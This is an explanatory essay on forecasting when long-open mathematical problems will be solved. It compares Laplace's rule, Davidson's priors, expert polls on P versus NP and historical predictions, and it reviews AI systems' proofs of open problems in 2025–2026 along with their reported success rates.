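Laplace's rule gives a new problem a 50% chance of being solved in its first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurd for anything ambitious. Tom Davidson tried to correct this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and for no more money. If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one failed trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson thought that far too high, because the rule's unrealistic first-year probability also inflates its estimates for every later year.

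His method keeps Laplace's trials but lets the forecaster choose the starting point. The first-trial probability, 1/*N*, is the chance of success on the very first attempt. A second number, *v*, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, expresses how firmly the forecaster holds that opinion. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2 and *v* = 1. Davidson's central choice for AGI was *N* = 300 and *v* = 1, which gave a 4% probability of AGI by 2036. The next table, from his figures, shows the effect of *v* when the first-trial probability is 1/100.

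| Virtual successes (*v*) | Yearly chance after 50 failures | Yearly chance after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

As failures mount, the chance hardly changes with *v* at 10, which is close to a constant hazard rate, but falls sharply with *v* at 0.1. So the dispute between Gott's rule and a constant rate depends largely on how confident a forecaster was about the problem's difficulty before anyone began. Davidson preferred values between 0.5 and 1 for AGI, and thought 10 would make sense only for someone with many very similar cases to learn from.

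The forecaster must also choose a start date. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, Davidson's forecast for 2036 was 12% if the count of failures began in 2000, 8.9% if it began in 1956 and 3.3% if it began in 1650. Starting in 5000 BC gave 0.22%, but only because a year in the Bronze Age counted as much as a year in the computer age. When Davidson weighted each year by world population, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as 168 trials. The years that the honeycomb conjecture remained open should be weighted in the same way.

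Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) describes two alternatives that Davidson tried to counting each calendar year as a trial. One counts a trial whenever total researcher-years spent on AI rise by 1%, and the other whenever the computing power behind the largest AI system to date rises by 1%. His central estimates for 2036 were 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power, against 4% with calendar years. The estimates rose because he expected both quantities to grow quickly, producing many trials in a short time. Similarly, a sudden influx of effort on a mathematical problem should bring the forecast forward, but a forecast based only on calendar years would not reflect it.

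All of these versions assume the same chance of success on every trial. But if a project must pass through several stages, its chance of success is almost zero at first, then rises to a peak and slowly declines. Davidson modelled this and found that after a few decades the yearly chances were within a factor of two of those from the simpler method.

### How much weight Davidson gave to conjectures

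To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compared AGI with four reference classes.

| Reference class | What it suggested for the first-trial probability | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
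| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The figure for conjectures comes from the AI Impacts data, which Davidson considered the best he had for any of the four classes. He still ranked conjectures last because he doubted that resolving one is much like developing AGI. That doubt should matter much less when forecasting mathematics. Davidson gave no class a numerical weight and settled on 1/300 by judgement.

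Such a forecaster should use a first-trial probability of about 1/118 rather than copying the 1/170. In Davidson's model the yearly chance falls with each failure, and when *v* = 1 the median wait is *N* − 1 trials. A first-trial probability of 1/170 therefore gives a median of 169 years, but the data that produced the 1/170 have a median of 117 years, which 1/118 matches. With 1/118, P versus NP at age 55 has a 5.5% chance of being solved within ten years, about a third of what Laplace's rule gives.

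### Sempere's test

In November 2022 Nuño Sempere set up a test that the rule could fail, described in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*. Sempere collected 206 open conjectures with the approximate year of each. They came from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems as of 1 November 2022, according to the archived dataset, *Math conjectures and their probabilities of survival* (2022). Sempere left out problems that had too little written about them to trace, including many conjectures about primes, and used the oldest version where several were equivalent.

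A conjecture that is *n* years old has a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) of being resolved within *m* years. Sempere's code, *Calculating the Laplace probability for unsolved mathematical conjectures*, computes this chance for each conjecture and then simulates 10,000 possible futures to see how many of the 206 are resolved. The last two columns of the next table apply the constant rates of Hisano and Sornette and of Bergal to the same 206 conjectures.

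| Period from November 2022 | Expected solutions, Laplace | 90% interval, Laplace | Expected at 0.01 a year | Expected at 0.006 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 years | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 years | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 19.6 | 11.8 |

The three-year check was due around the end of 2025, and Sempere appears not to have published a score. Anyone could still calculate one by counting how many of the 206 entries were solved by the deadline. Sempere specified that any conjecture found to have been solved before the start should be removed from the dataset rather than counted as a success. Solutions from 2026 belong to the five-year check.

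A tally of well-known results is no substitute, because it could include problems outside the 206 and would miss obscure entries that someone settled quietly. Between late 2022 and late 2025, for example, mathematicians found a single tile that covers the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and they disproved the bunkbed conjecture about random networks and the Mizohata–Takeuchi conjecture about waves. These results count only if the problems they settled were among the 206.

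A three-year score would do little to distinguish the rules, because if the true rate were 0.01 a year, about six conjectures would be resolved, which is inside Laplace's interval. The ten-year count separates them better, since both constant rates give expected totals below the range of 23 to 40. Sempere planned to become more sceptical of using Laplace's rule in arbitrary fields if a count fell outside the 99% interval. One possible fix would be to add imaginary failures to the formula until it matched the three-year count, then check the adjusted rule against the five-year and ten-year counts.

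The intervals are probably too narrow, because the simulation treats the 206 outcomes as independent. A new technique can settle several conjectures at once, and a change in how mathematicians work can speed up or slow down progress on all of them. If the pace in a given three years were half or double the usual one, Laplace's 10.7 expected solutions would become about 5 or about 21. Both are outside the 90% interval, even if the rule's estimate of the usual pace is correct. If the shared pace varies this much, watching 206 conjectures over one period is close to making a single observation. Data from more periods would therefore help more than data on more conjectures. Sempere suggested getting another period without waiting by starting from Wikipedia's 2015 list, fitting the rule to what mathematicians had solved by 2018, and testing it on 2022.

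## What experts predicted about long-open problems

People who work on a problem know which methods have failed and how far the best partial results fall short. Laplace's rule and constant-rate forecasts don't use this knowledge, so experts should do better than both if it helps predict timing. The fullest record of expert forecasts for a single problem comes from Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, who has polled colleagues three times on P versus NP.

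### Three polls on P versus NP

Gasarch polled 100 people, mostly theorists reached by email and through newsgroups, for *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), and 79 of them directly answered the question of when P versus NP would be resolved. Gasarch repeated the poll with 152 respondents in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (2012) and with 124 in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). The next table groups the published counts into longer periods and adds the medians.

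| Date of a solution | 2002 poll | 2012 poll | 2019 poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020–2039 | 23 | 35 | 46 |
| 2040–2059 | 17 | 15 | 23 |
| 2060–2099 | 5 | 28 | 12 |
| 2100 or later | 12 | 15 | 33 |
| "Never" or "a long time" | 5 | 27 | 18 |
| Median decade among those who named a date | 2030s | 2050s | 2040s |
| Median wait from the year of the survey | About 36 years | About 45 years | About 30 years |

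If "never" and "a long time" are counted as later than any date, the first median stays in the 2030s, but the second moves to the 2060s and the third to the 2050s. The 2019 figures are also slightly off, since they add up to 132 answers from 124 people.

The median predicted solution date moved about 11 years later between the first survey, in 2001, and the last, in 2018. It would not have moved if the respondents had been sure of a particular date. It would have moved 17 years under a constant hazard rate, which keeps the expected wait the same, and 34 years under Gott's rule, which lengthens the wait as the problem ages. The medians in the first two surveys, about 2037 and 2055, are fairly close to the 2031 and 2051 that Gott's rule gives. In 2018, however, the respondents' median moved earlier, to about 2048, while Gott's rule gives 2065.

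That new optimism amazed Gasarch, who saw little or no progress on the problem after 2012. One respondent, Ryan Krusinga, expected artificial mathematicians to make the solution come sooner, but the change may also come from differences in who answered the polls and how they answered. Only 28 people took part in both of the first two polls. In the first poll, 21 of the 100 people gave no direct answer on timing, but nobody answered "don't know" in 2019, when Gasarch first used an online form.

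Some respondents answered more than one poll. David Barrington of the University of Massachusetts predicted 2030 in the first poll and, ten years later, 2040 in the second. Clyde Kruskal of the University of Maryland predicted 2036 in the first poll and kept that date in the third "so that I can be wrong only once".

### Scoring the 2002 poll

All 17 people who named a date before 2020 in the first poll were wrong. They included Juris Hartmanis, one of the founders of complexity theory, who expected a solution by 2012, and László Lovász and Neil Immerman, who both said 2017. The 17 failures are weaker evidence against the forecasters than the count suggests, because they all follow from the single observation that the problem was still open at the end of 2019. No later date could have been proved wrong by then.

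It is fairer to treat the whole poll as one forecast. Since 17 of 79 people expected a solution before 2020, the group in effect gave it a 22% chance, for a Brier score of 0.046. A constant rate of 0.01 a year from the start of 2002 gives a 16% chance and a score of 0.027, while Laplace's rule gives 36% and a score of 0.13. The theorists as a group therefore did clearly better than Laplace's rule and slightly worse than the constant rate, which Hisano and Sornette had not yet estimated at the time of the poll. A single outcome can't show which method is better. The group's forecast rises faster after 2020, implying a 38% chance of a solution by the end of 2029, against 24% for the constant rate.

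Counting how many respondents named each date is also a crude way to measure probability. If all 79 respondents had agreed on a 1% chance each year, each might have named the median date, around 2071, and the poll would have seemed to give no chance of a solution by 2019. Even a single date can be ambiguous. Peter Shor, known for the quantum algorithm that factors large numbers, chose the 2050s in the third poll, but explained that nobody can see more than 30 years ahead and that he meant only "not before then".

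Stephen Fenner of the University of South Carolina told Gasarch that nobody would ever resolve the problem, and offered to bet $5,000 that it would stay open for 5 years, $1,000 for 10, $500 for 20 and $200 for 40. The first three periods have passed, and Fenner would have won all three bets. The shrinking stakes suggest less confidence over longer periods, but we can't convert them into probabilities without knowing what the other side was to put up.

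### Always fifty years away

Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, predicted 2050 in the first poll. In the third, Fortnow replied, "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future."

A Poisson process has a constant hazard rate, so the expected remaining wait is the same however long the problem has been open. If Fortnow's 50 years is a median wait, the chance of a solution is about 1.4% a year, or 13% in any ten years. If it is a mean, the chance is 2% a year, or 18% in ten.

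The predicted date moves every year, so it can never turn out wrong. The rate behind it can be tested in principle, but not with this one problem. With a median wait of 50 years, P versus NP had about a 71% chance of remaining unsolved from 2001 to 2026, so it is not surprising that it did. Fortnow's answer also assumes that the rate is known.

In the second poll, Paul Beame of the University of Washington relied on the problem's age instead. The question was 40 years old, so Beame offered to "bet even money" on a solution within the next 40, the same odds Gott's rule gives. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, argued that a proof depends on knowledge nobody has yet, and so did not know whether to think in decades, centuries or millennia. Aaronson's uncertainty about the timescale is close to the starting assumption behind Gott's rule.

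P versus NP is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), posted on Computational Complexity on 3 December, Fortnow expects to see no proof in a lifetime "by man or machine", because Fortnow sees no good approaches to the problem. A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would have to be just as confident that human mathematicians would fail for centuries. The objection in effect measures the forecast by the amount of research done instead of by years. Fortnow would presumably reply that more effort helps little when nobody knows where to direct it.

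### How the answer affects the date

In Gasarch's third poll, 88% of respondents thought that P and NP are different. Gasarch asked these people to imagine that three respected theorists told them the question had been settled, but not which way. Of the 89 who replied, 17 said they would bet in that case that P equals NP.

These 17 were consistent. A proof that P equals NP could be a single clever algorithm, which someone might find any day, whereas a proof that they differ has to rule out every possible fast algorithm. Someone who is 90% sure that P and NP differ should, on hearing tomorrow that the problem has been solved, conclude that they are probably equal if a proof was more than nine times as likely to arrive that day if they are equal than if they differ. A forecast of when a problem will be solved therefore depends partly on which answer the forecaster expects.

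Theorists have also been wrong about what the answer would be. Lane Hemaspaandra, who edits the column that published the polls, recalled in his introduction to the second poll that most theorists had once believed the problem classes NL and coNL were different. Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi proved them equal in 1987. Someone who expected only a proof that they differed could not have given a sensible date for that result.

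### Hilbert's three problems

The most famous forecast about open problems comes from a story about David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Conrey, 2011) reports that Hilbert predicted in a lecture how long three problems would remain open. One was the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Another was Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*^*n* + *y*^*n* = *z*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. The third was whether 2 to the power of the square root of 2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The lecture is usually dated to 1919, so the next table counts the waits from that year.

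| Problem | Hilbert's reported forecast | Year of proof | Wait from 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Within a few years | 2026 | 107 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Some people in the room would live to see it | 1994 | 75 years |
| Transcendence of 2^√2 | Not for thousands of years | 1930 | 11 years |

Hilbert predicted the order of the three proofs exactly backwards, which a random guess would do one time in six. His forecast for Fermat's Last Theorem may have been right, if a student of about twenty in the audience lived to 95. His errors in timing are more informative. He reportedly expected one proof to take at least a hundred times longer than it did, and another to come within a few years when it has taken more than a century.

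Others also underestimated the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis. Conrey notes that in 1906 E. W. Barnes assigned it to J. E. Littlewood as a doctoral thesis topic. Hilbert seems to have become less hopeful with age, or perhaps only more curious. Conrey also reports Hilbert saying that his first question on waking from a thousand-year sleep would be whether anyone had solved the problem.

The story has probably been exaggerated in retelling. Conrey gives it as an anecdote, without a date or a transcript. In another version, Hilbert says only that nobody in the hall would live to see the transcendence proof, which is also wrong, but a much smaller error. The story is good evidence that a brilliant mathematician can badly misjudge a problem's difficulty, but poor evidence of how often that happens.

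### A wager on consciousness

P versus NP and Hilbert's three problems are all well-posed, but for some open questions people also disagree about what would count as an answer. The best-known dated forecast on such a question is a 1998 bet about consciousness. The neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness, according to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*.

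Koch and Chalmers had bet on an easier part of the subject, the neural correlates of consciousness, which are the patterns of brain activity that accompany each experience. Chalmers was known for what he called the hard problem, which is why any physical process should come with conscious experience at all. Nautilus' *Finding the Neural Correlates to Consciousness Is Still a Good Bet* reports that Koch thought 25 years was more than enough time to find the correlates. He already had a candidate, developed with Francis Crick, in which brain cells firing together about 40 times a second underlie consciousness.

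By the time the bet fell due in June 2023, many competing theories had replaced that one. Koch had moved to integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system exchange information. On the evening that Koch and Chalmers settled the bet, researchers presented tests of that theory against global workspace theory, in which consciousness is the brain's way of spotlighting important information. Some results favoured one theory and some the other. Chalmers said the matter was clearly unresolved, and Koch agreed and gave him the wine.

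The word "clear" decided the bet, as Scientific American points out. Chalmers could win without showing that any theory was false, because disagreement among the experts was enough. The wording also left the two bettors to judge the outcome themselves, and a more stubborn loser might have disputed whether the evidence was clear. Terms this vague favour whoever bets against success on an unformalised problem.

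Koch then renewed the bet for another 25 years, so he predicted the same wait in 2023 as in 1998. This is consistent with a constant hazard rate, but also with Koch being an optimist who always thinks 25 years is enough. Two forecasts from one person are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Yearly predictions of no progress

Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan, who write the blog *Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP*, have published predictions for the coming year, some of them jokes, and scored them later. *Predictions* (Lipton, 2011) lists four successes, three failures and three undecided cases among ten predictions for 2010. One successful prediction was that nobody would prove that circuits for SAT need at least 1,000 × *n* components. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and *n* is the size of the input. Such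 a proof would fall far short of separating P from NP, and Lipton called the prediction easy.

*Predicting Predictions For the 20s* (Lipton and Regan, 2020) records that the same prediction was still on the list for 2019 and came true again. None of that year's five new predictions, all of which required something to change, clearly came true. Lipton and Regan had expected, for example, that deep learning would be able to factor whole numbers and that SAT-solving programs would stop improving. They claimed partial credit for one prediction, about quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones.

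Their scoring also shows that people can disagree about whether a loosely worded forecast came true. They had predicted that someone would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or make "notable progress" on one, and they counted the prediction as correct because of a paper related to the Riemann hypothesis. A number theorist replied in the comments that the paper was not significant progress.

Forecasters who always predict no progress on a long-open problem will usually be right, but that record alone is weak evidence of skill. Someone who predicted every year from 1860 that nobody would prove the Riemann hypothesis that year would have been right 166 times in 167, and wrong only in 2026. The Brier score barely penalizes this strategy. If a problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year, always forecasting 1% scores 0.0099 a year on average, and always forecasting zero scores 0.01. Lipton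 argued, following a suggestion from Regan's research on chess, that a successful prediction should count only to the extent that it beats a reasonable prior probability.

A forecast of change can also be wrong for years and then come true. Lipton predicted in both 2010 and 2011 that a computer scientist would win a Nobel Prize. The prediction failed again in 2019, but in 2024 Geoffrey Hinton shared the prize in physics. In the second poll, Barrington forecast that theorists would prove L = RL by 2020, but the deadline passed without a proof. L = RL means roughly that random choices don't help a computer with very little memory. Computational Complexity's *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!* (2019) shows that Gasarch had been just as hopeful. Many theorists thought that L = RL, unlike P versus NP, was within reach.

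### Why so few forecasts can be scored

Lipton has served on several committees that wrote ten-year research plans. Each time, he asked to see the plan from ten years earlier to judge how well such plans turn out, but nobody ever produced one.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little to learn from. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with. Some of these problems also affect the P versus NP polls, which have a clear question and a baseline but lack individual probabilities, and the Koch–Chalmers bet, which has a deadline but a vague criterion.

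In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored probability forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997, some looking as far as 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts over decades on some subjects but not others, and nobody has run a comparable study on mathematical problems.

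The expert forecasts that people remember are a biased sample. Hilbert's is famous because it was so wrong, and people would not retell the story of a mathematician who said in 1919 that the Riemann hypothesis would take about a century. In the second poll, Beame cited a 1986 magazine article in which two prominent researchers expected a solution to P versus NP by 2000, but nobody has collected the cautious remarks that their colleagues must have made at the time. Gasarch's polls largely avoid this bias because he published the answers before anyone knew which would fail. They have a different bias, because people poll experts only about problems that are still open. Nobody polled theorists in 1986 on when someone would settle whether NL equals coNL, and the question was settled a year later.

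## How AI proofs in 2025 and 2026 tested the forecasts

Nearly all the forecasters so far assumed that people would find the proofs. Between late 2025 and November 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of open problems. Most were minor, but they included the Riemann hypothesis and the question of whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, two of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems.

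### A year of solutions

The first successes were literature searches. In October 2025 Sawhney and Sellke asked ChatGPT whether anyone had already solved problems listed as open in Bloom's index of Erdős problems. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that they found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others. By December Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia was producing new proofs. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), one of them answered a question that Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980 about when a certain infinite sum must be irrational.

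On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a much better-known problem. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with more pairs than he conjectured was possible, using algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the question before. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model.

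Larger results then came almost every month. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) dates many of them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked on several with its model Claude. They found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture about polynomial maps in July and a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere in August. In September OpenAI proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved that this can also happen with no outside force. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

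OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presented a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Scott Aaronson reported two more results on his blog in November. The startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage quantum computers can have on most inputs. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the lowest-weight sets of links that connect a network, and credited an AI with its main ideas.

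| Problem | Posed | Settled | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős and Graham's irrational sum | 1980 | December 2025 | 45 |
| Unit distances | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | 1939 | July 2026 | 87 |
| Complex structure on the six-sphere | 1947 | August 2026 | 79 |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force | 2000 | September 2026 | 26 |
| Local smoothing | 1991 | October 2026 | 35 |
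| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | 2009 | November 2026 | 17 |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force | 1934 | November 2026 | 92 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 |
| Deterministic linear-time spanning trees | 1995 or earlier | November 2026 | At least 31 |

Some of these dates are debatable. The question about fluids goes back at least to Jean Leray's 1934 work, but the version with a force is dated here to the official prize statement of 2000. The spanning-tree question has no single origin, though it was certainly open by 1995, when David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published a linear-time algorithm that relies on random choices.

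People can disagree about whether even a well-posed problem has been solved. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of math problems written in Lean, notes that OpenAI's September result establishes two of the four alternatives in the official Navier–Stokes prize statement. Liu replies that mathematicians expected the version with a force to be much easier and find it less interesting. Two people who had bet on "the Navier–Stokes problem" could have disagreed about who won, at least until the second proof arrived in November.

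Four Millennium problems are still open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the Yang–Mills mass gap. The two-dimensional case of the Jacobian conjecture, which Liu describes as the case experts mostly care about, is also open. In August 2026 Bloom's index still listed 652 open problems.

The ages in the table are almost no help in estimating how fast AI is solving problems. If every open problem has the same chance of being solved this year, the solved ones are a random sample of the open ones, and their ages look the same whether that chance is 1% or 10%. A jump in the hazard rate shows up in the fraction of open problems that are solved.

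### The forecasts made beforehand

Scientific American published *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* in February 2026, the same week that AI systems were attempting First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians had proved but not yet published. The article described AI as "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". OpenAI announced the unit distance result about fourteen weeks later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within the year.

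The judgement may have been right about the systems available in February. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told the magazine that every individual result so far had been "vastly overhyped" in parts of the internet. The judgement had no date or probability attached, so nobody can give it a Brier score. But anyone planning research would have taken "nowhere near" to mean years away.

In August 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* similarly judged the six remaining Millennium problems to be as far out of reach for AI as for humans. It also mentioned the opposing view of Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who thought more computing power might be enough. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

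Some older forecasts did better. The Decoder reports that in 2000 Timothy Gowers expected a golden age in which computers would do the boring parts of mathematics. He thought it would be short because, within the next century, computers would prove theorems well enough to revolutionise pure research. He was right about the direction, but a forecast that covers a century is hard to get wrong in its first 25 years. In 2023 Terence Tao predicted that AI could be a reliable co-author of mathematical research by 2026. This forecast was much more specific, and The Decoder counts it as accurate, although people could still disagree about what "reliable" required.

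In Gasarch's 2018 poll, Ryan Krusinga expected artificial mathematicians to speed up the answer to P versus NP. Krusinga was right that AI would become good enough to help with advanced proofs, but named no year, so the forecast itself remains unscored. Oliver Friedman predicted in the same poll that a neural-network proof assistant would find the proof, and that people would be able to verify every step without any intuition for why the result was true. Hal Gabow expected an answer by 2029 because too many smart people were working on the problem for it to last. Gasarch asked in reply whether the same reasoning meant that the Riemann hypothesis would be solved soon.

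The rules based on age and past waits gave probabilities, so they can be scored. At the start of 2026, a constant rate of 0.01 gave the Riemann hypothesis a 1% chance of being proved that year, and Gott's rule gave it 0.6%. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.99, where 1 is the worst possible. This test is unfair, since the Riemann hypothesis is scored here only because someone proved it.

The six Millennium problems are a fairer test because the list has been fixed since 2000. If each problem has a constant 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance that two or more are solved in a given year is about one in 700. It is one in 400 at the highest rate estimated from past conjectures (0.013) and one in 1,900 at the lowest (0.006). Those odds exaggerate the surprise a little, because two solutions in any earlier year would have attracted as much attention. The chance of two or more solutions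 in at least one of the 26 years is about 4%.

The total number of solutions is still consistent with a constant rate of 1% a year for each problem. Mathematicians and AI systems have now settled three of the seven problems in 26 years. At that rate, the expected number was 1.6, and the chance of three or more was about 20%. The evidence against a constant rate is that one solution came in the first 25 years and two came in the last three months, and that those two had a common cause.

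### Success rates where the attempts are known

A few groups have published how many problems their systems attempted. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's index labelled open, and experts graded 200 candidate solutions. LeanMarathon reports that 6.5% of these, or 13, were meaningfully correct. Quanta reports that only four of the 13 were new, while the other nine were old solutions that people had forgotten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The count mixes proving new results with finding old ones, and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open.

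In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) avoided the grading problem by accepting only proofs that Lean had checked. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, gives a language model a Lean file with a gap where the proof should be. The model fills in what it can, then tries again using Lean's error messages. In the full version, many attempts share a pool of partial proofs, other models rank the most promising ones, and a specialised prover works on the smaller gaps.

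They ran the system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean and solved nine. These nine, some of which are variants of the original question, come from seven numbered problems and had been open for 30 to 56 years. A basic version without the shared pool or the specialised prover later solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones. When the system failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. In other cases it relied on "known" theorems that do not exist.

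The same team tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and proved 44. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) then gave the same 492 to ordinary language models with a few simple tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, at an average of about $10 each. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of 100 chosen at random.

| Run | Problems attempted | Newly solved | Share |
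|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, reported January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems labelled open | 4 | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements in Lean | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 492 integer-sequence conjectures | 44 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, August 2026 | The same 492 | 147 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 100 of the 492 | 44 | 44% |
| Internal OpenAI model, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results | 9% |

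The last row comes from a mass release of 722 manuscripts, which Liu describes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen. The 9% figure counts each group of results as one solved problem, so it may be slightly too high or too low.

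The kind of problem matters as much as the system. Experts judged OpenAI's solutions to about five of the ten First Proof lemmas correct, and Aletheia had six accepted. These rates were far above those on open problems at the time, but the lemmas were known to be provable because their authors had already proved them. The integer-sequence conjectures had probably received little attention, so some may have needed only an afternoon of competent work. Adamczewski found that one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had posed 37% of them, and that for 47% of the conjectures the encyclopedia entry on the sequence lists no references.

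These rates understate what the models can solve because they count only Lean proofs. Epoch AI points out that the unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it depends on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A model could solve such a problem and still fail the test. All the runs also used problems with exact statements, so they don't directly show whether AI speeds up work on unformalised problems.

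### Why lists of successes overstate the rate

Most announcements report only successes. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten solved problems and put the computing cost at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that there was no word on how many other problems had the same amount spent on them without being solved. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the model solves every problem it tries or one in a hundred.

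Leaving out failures also makes solutions look cheaper than they are, because the failed attempts have to be paid for too. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of their Erdős run at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 open problems resolved with AI, along with the year each was proposed. It counts only problems classified as fully resolved, and 14 of the 50 are related to Erdős. The table shows which kinds of problem AI can solve, but it leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI succeeds. According to the paper, some entries may turn out to contain errors or repeat earlier work.

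A success rate per attempt is also different from a hazard rate. To convert one to the other, a forecaster needs to know how often people try each problem and how much the systems improve between tries. *Formal Conjectures* comes closer to providing a hazard rate because it follows a frozen set of 100 statements over time. The first modest runs solved none of them. By October 2026 the maintainers had reclassified 17 as solved, but someone had settled three of those before the set existed, which leaves 14 new solutions among 97 problems. The library opened in May 2025, so the set was at most 17 months old and the hazard rate was at least 11% a year. A rate of 1% a year would have produced only one or two solutions on average.

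Part of that difference comes from the choice of problems. The 1% figure is for famous conjectures, and obscure ones were being solved faster than that before AI arrived. Quanta reports that 111 problems on Bloom's index changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, when the index held fewer than 1,000. That is several per cent a year, though an unknown number of the changes came from rediscovered proofs. AI may mainly have supplied attention to the neglected problems. That explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, which had been attracting attention since 1859.

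### What a jump does to a constant-rate method

Suppose the hazard rate jumps from 1% a year to 10%. The half-life of an open problem falls from 69 years to 7, and its chance of being solved within ten years rises from 10% to 63%.

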